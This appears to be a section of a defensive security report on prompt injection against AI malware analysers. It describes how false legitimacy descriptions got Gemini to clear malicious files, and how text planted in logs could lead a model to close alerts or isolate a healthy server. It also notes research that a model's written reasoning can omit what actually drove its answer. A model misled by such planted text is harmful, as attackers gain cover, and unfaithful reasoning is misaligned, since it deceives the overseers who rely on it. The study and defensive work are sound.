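In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) at 78ResearchLab in Seoul tested false descriptions independently of Talos. They added text that presented the malware as a legitimate product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious features. The text contained no commands to the model, and the suspicious features stayed visible.

The researchers began with 50 malicious Windows programs, 35 of which Gemini 2.5 Pro rated malicious before any change. Plain commands to override the model's instructions changed none of these 35 verdicts to "benign", but the false description changed 30. The researchers prepared the text in advance and allowed only one query per file, rather than rewriting the text until it worked. The table shows the verdicts on the altered files, including 40 malicious Linux programs.

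| Model | Windows files rated benign | Windows files rated anything but malicious | Linux files rated benign | Linux files rated anything but malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never rated an altered file benign, but they often rated altered files "suspicious" instead of "malicious". The lower rating can still help an attacker if analysts handle the most serious alerts first. The figure for GPT-5.5 Pro probably overstates the attack's effect, because the researchers chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both before and after the change. If all nine were among the 35, the false description downgraded at most 16 of them.

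The description worked less well on the Linux files. Many of these were built to take over small internet-connected devices, and Choi and colleagues think these files' features matched the claimed product less closely. On the Windows files, a description that explained the suspicious features worked about twice as often as a general claim that the file had a harmless purpose.

The same changes also affected Windows Defender, a conventional product. It had detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files, but it missed 10 of those 39 after the change. The researchers attribute this to the files' changed structure, since Defender does not interpret the description. They left the executable code unchanged but did not run the altered files to confirm that they still worked.

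These results fit Talos's finding that the effect varies widely. They also show that a model's resistance to obvious commands is a poor measure of its resistance to misleading evidence.

### Text in logs and alerts

Attackers can also write text into logs, often without breaking into anything. When a login attempt fails, the server records the username the person entered. A web server records the URL a visitor requested and the user-agent string, which is text the browser sends to identify itself. When a detector builds an alert from these records, the attacker's text can appear alongside text the detector generated.

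A security team may use a language model to summarise alerts, group related ones or suggest which to close. An attacker could then write in one of the fields the model reads that the activity is a planned test. If the model can also disconnect computers from the network, the attacker may instead try to make it disconnect a healthy server.

Log fields usually hold less text than a file, and the attacker can't be sure that the model will read a particular entry. But the attacker can create thousands of entries with different wordings with little effort. The success rates from Talos and from Choi and colleagues come from malware, so they do not predict how often a message in a log would work. The closest evidence comes from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, where an instruction was hidden in a log file, and from the intrusion detector that was misled by false reference notes.

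*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should expect such failures in normal operation and prepare to respond to them. A security team could apply this by keeping the original record next to the model's summary, so an analyst can see which words came from outside.

### Separating claims from facts

The simplest defence is to mark everything from the sample as untrusted. In Choi's system, the prompt encloses strings, commands and program code in markers and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. Fetterman likewise recommends that models treat this text "as evidence, never as instruction".

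This rule helps against commands, but a model can follow it and still treat a false description as true, because the description is presented as evidence. Choi and colleagues therefore tried a stricter prompt, which told Gemini that attackers control the strings and that it must verify any claims a file contains about itself. Gemini then rated 15 of 35 malicious files benign, down from 29. The test included only malicious files, so it does not measure how many legitimate programs the stricter prompt would lead the model to treat as suspicious.

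They recommend checking claims outside the model as well. Software companies often sign their programs with a secret cryptographic key, and ordinary software can verify the signature. An attacker can copy a company's name into a file but cannot produce the company's signature without the key. The evidence given to the model can then include whether a claimed publisher is verified, unverified or contradicted, so the model doesn't have to judge this from the text.

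### Taking the verdict away from the model

Another approach is to let the model describe the evidence while a fixed rule decides the verdict. Choi had language models list separate claims about each file, with a category and a severity from 1 to 5 for each claim. A program then computed

score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose a model reports suspicious system functions at severity 5, a way of surviving restarts at severity 4 and a network address at severity 3. With the weights and multipliers in *MARS*, the score is

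2.2 × 1.5 + 2.0 × 1.25 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 6.8

If scores of 6 or more count as malicious and scores below 3 as benign, the file's score of 6.8 makes it malicious. One false sign of legitimacy at the highest severity subtracts 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which lowers the score to 4.55 and makes the file suspicious but not benign. Two such signs would lower it to 2.3, which is benign. An attacker who made the model leave out the damaging claims would not need either sign.

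The fixed rule also reduced accuracy. Across six language models and 1,195 programs, direct verdicts were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate than verdicts from scored claims. When Choi removed certain indicators from the evidence, the scored claims also lost more detections than the direct verdicts did. The main benefit of the fixed rule is that an analyst can see exactly how each claim affected the score and can change the rule later without running the model again.

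### Using several detectors

ESET advises against letting a single language model decide whether code is safe, according to ITmedia. Running the same model several times is a weak substitute. If an injected message had an independent 35% chance of succeeding in each run, a majority vote of three runs would still be wrong 28% of the time. Clearing a file only when all three runs call it benign would reduce that to about 4%. But runs of one model on the same text are not independent, and a message that fools the model once may fool it every time.

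A conventional classifier makes a better second detector because it does not interpret the text's meaning. If it missed 10% of malware and its errors were independent of the language model's, only 3.5% of malware would get past both. The Windows Defender result suggests that the errors may be related, because added text can change the features that a conventional detector uses. Requiring both detectors to clear a file also produces more false alarms, as with layered intrusion detectors.

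Juraj Janosik of ESET, quoted by Help Net Security, favours adding layers such as reputation systems and sandboxes. A sandbox runs a program in isolation and records what it does. A false comment does not directly affect the program's behaviour there, although malware can try to detect the sandbox and act harmlessly.

### Limiting actions and using the message as a clue

Even with these defences, the model's permissions need to be limited in case it is deceived, as with any other AI agent. ESET points out that an agent may call other programs to unpack or decode malware, which gives attackers more software to target.

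The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises advice that companies and research groups sent to NIST. Several, including the security company CrowdStrike, called for at least one control outside the model that enforces fixed rules. In malware analysis, such a control could limit the model to read-only access and require a person's approval before the model closes a serious alert.

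Defenders can also use the attacker's message as evidence, because legitimate programs have little reason to contain a message assuring an AI analyst that they are harmless. Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless* reports that Check Point's own AI tool flagged the June 2025 program as malicious and pointed out the injection attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated the false descriptions in *ALIBI* as suspicious for the same reason.

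A rule that flagged every instruction to an AI would probably produce far more false alerts than real ones, as intrusion detectors do, because many legitimate programs now contain prompts. CAIRN's lowest level confirms only that a file contains AI-related text, while the next looks for combinations of signs that the malware uses it. A rule for messages aimed at analysts' AI tools could similarly look for text that discourages analysis or claims that the file is safe.

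### What conventional monitoring may miss

On 2 November 2026, NIST published its report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other groups, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop identified a gap in detection, because conventional monitoring of networks, computers and user accounts may not capture prompt injection. This reflects the participants' experience and opinions, not a measured detection rate.

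A message in a malware sample that is meant to mislead an AI model can pass unnoticed if no scanner is set to search for it, even though a scanner could find it. The activity around the analysis looks normal, because the network monitor records a file's text going to the usual AI service and the account monitor records an authorised user. The model then returns a wrong verdict, which may look like any other verdict.

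Participants recommended recording more of what happens inside AI systems, which they called reasoning-layer telemetry. The programme in NIST (2026) shows that a speaker from the AI security company Zenity made a similar argument at the workshop. These records could include the model's written reasoning, but Choi cites research by Turpin and colleagues showing that such explanations can leave out what influenced an answer. Investigators would also need the exact input, the model version and any actions the model took. Even then, random sampling might prevent them from reproducing the incident.

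MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its incident-response guidance and may update its guidance on logs. It also reports that a workshop called for more work on revoking compromised agents' credentials and permissions, since disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can still use other services.
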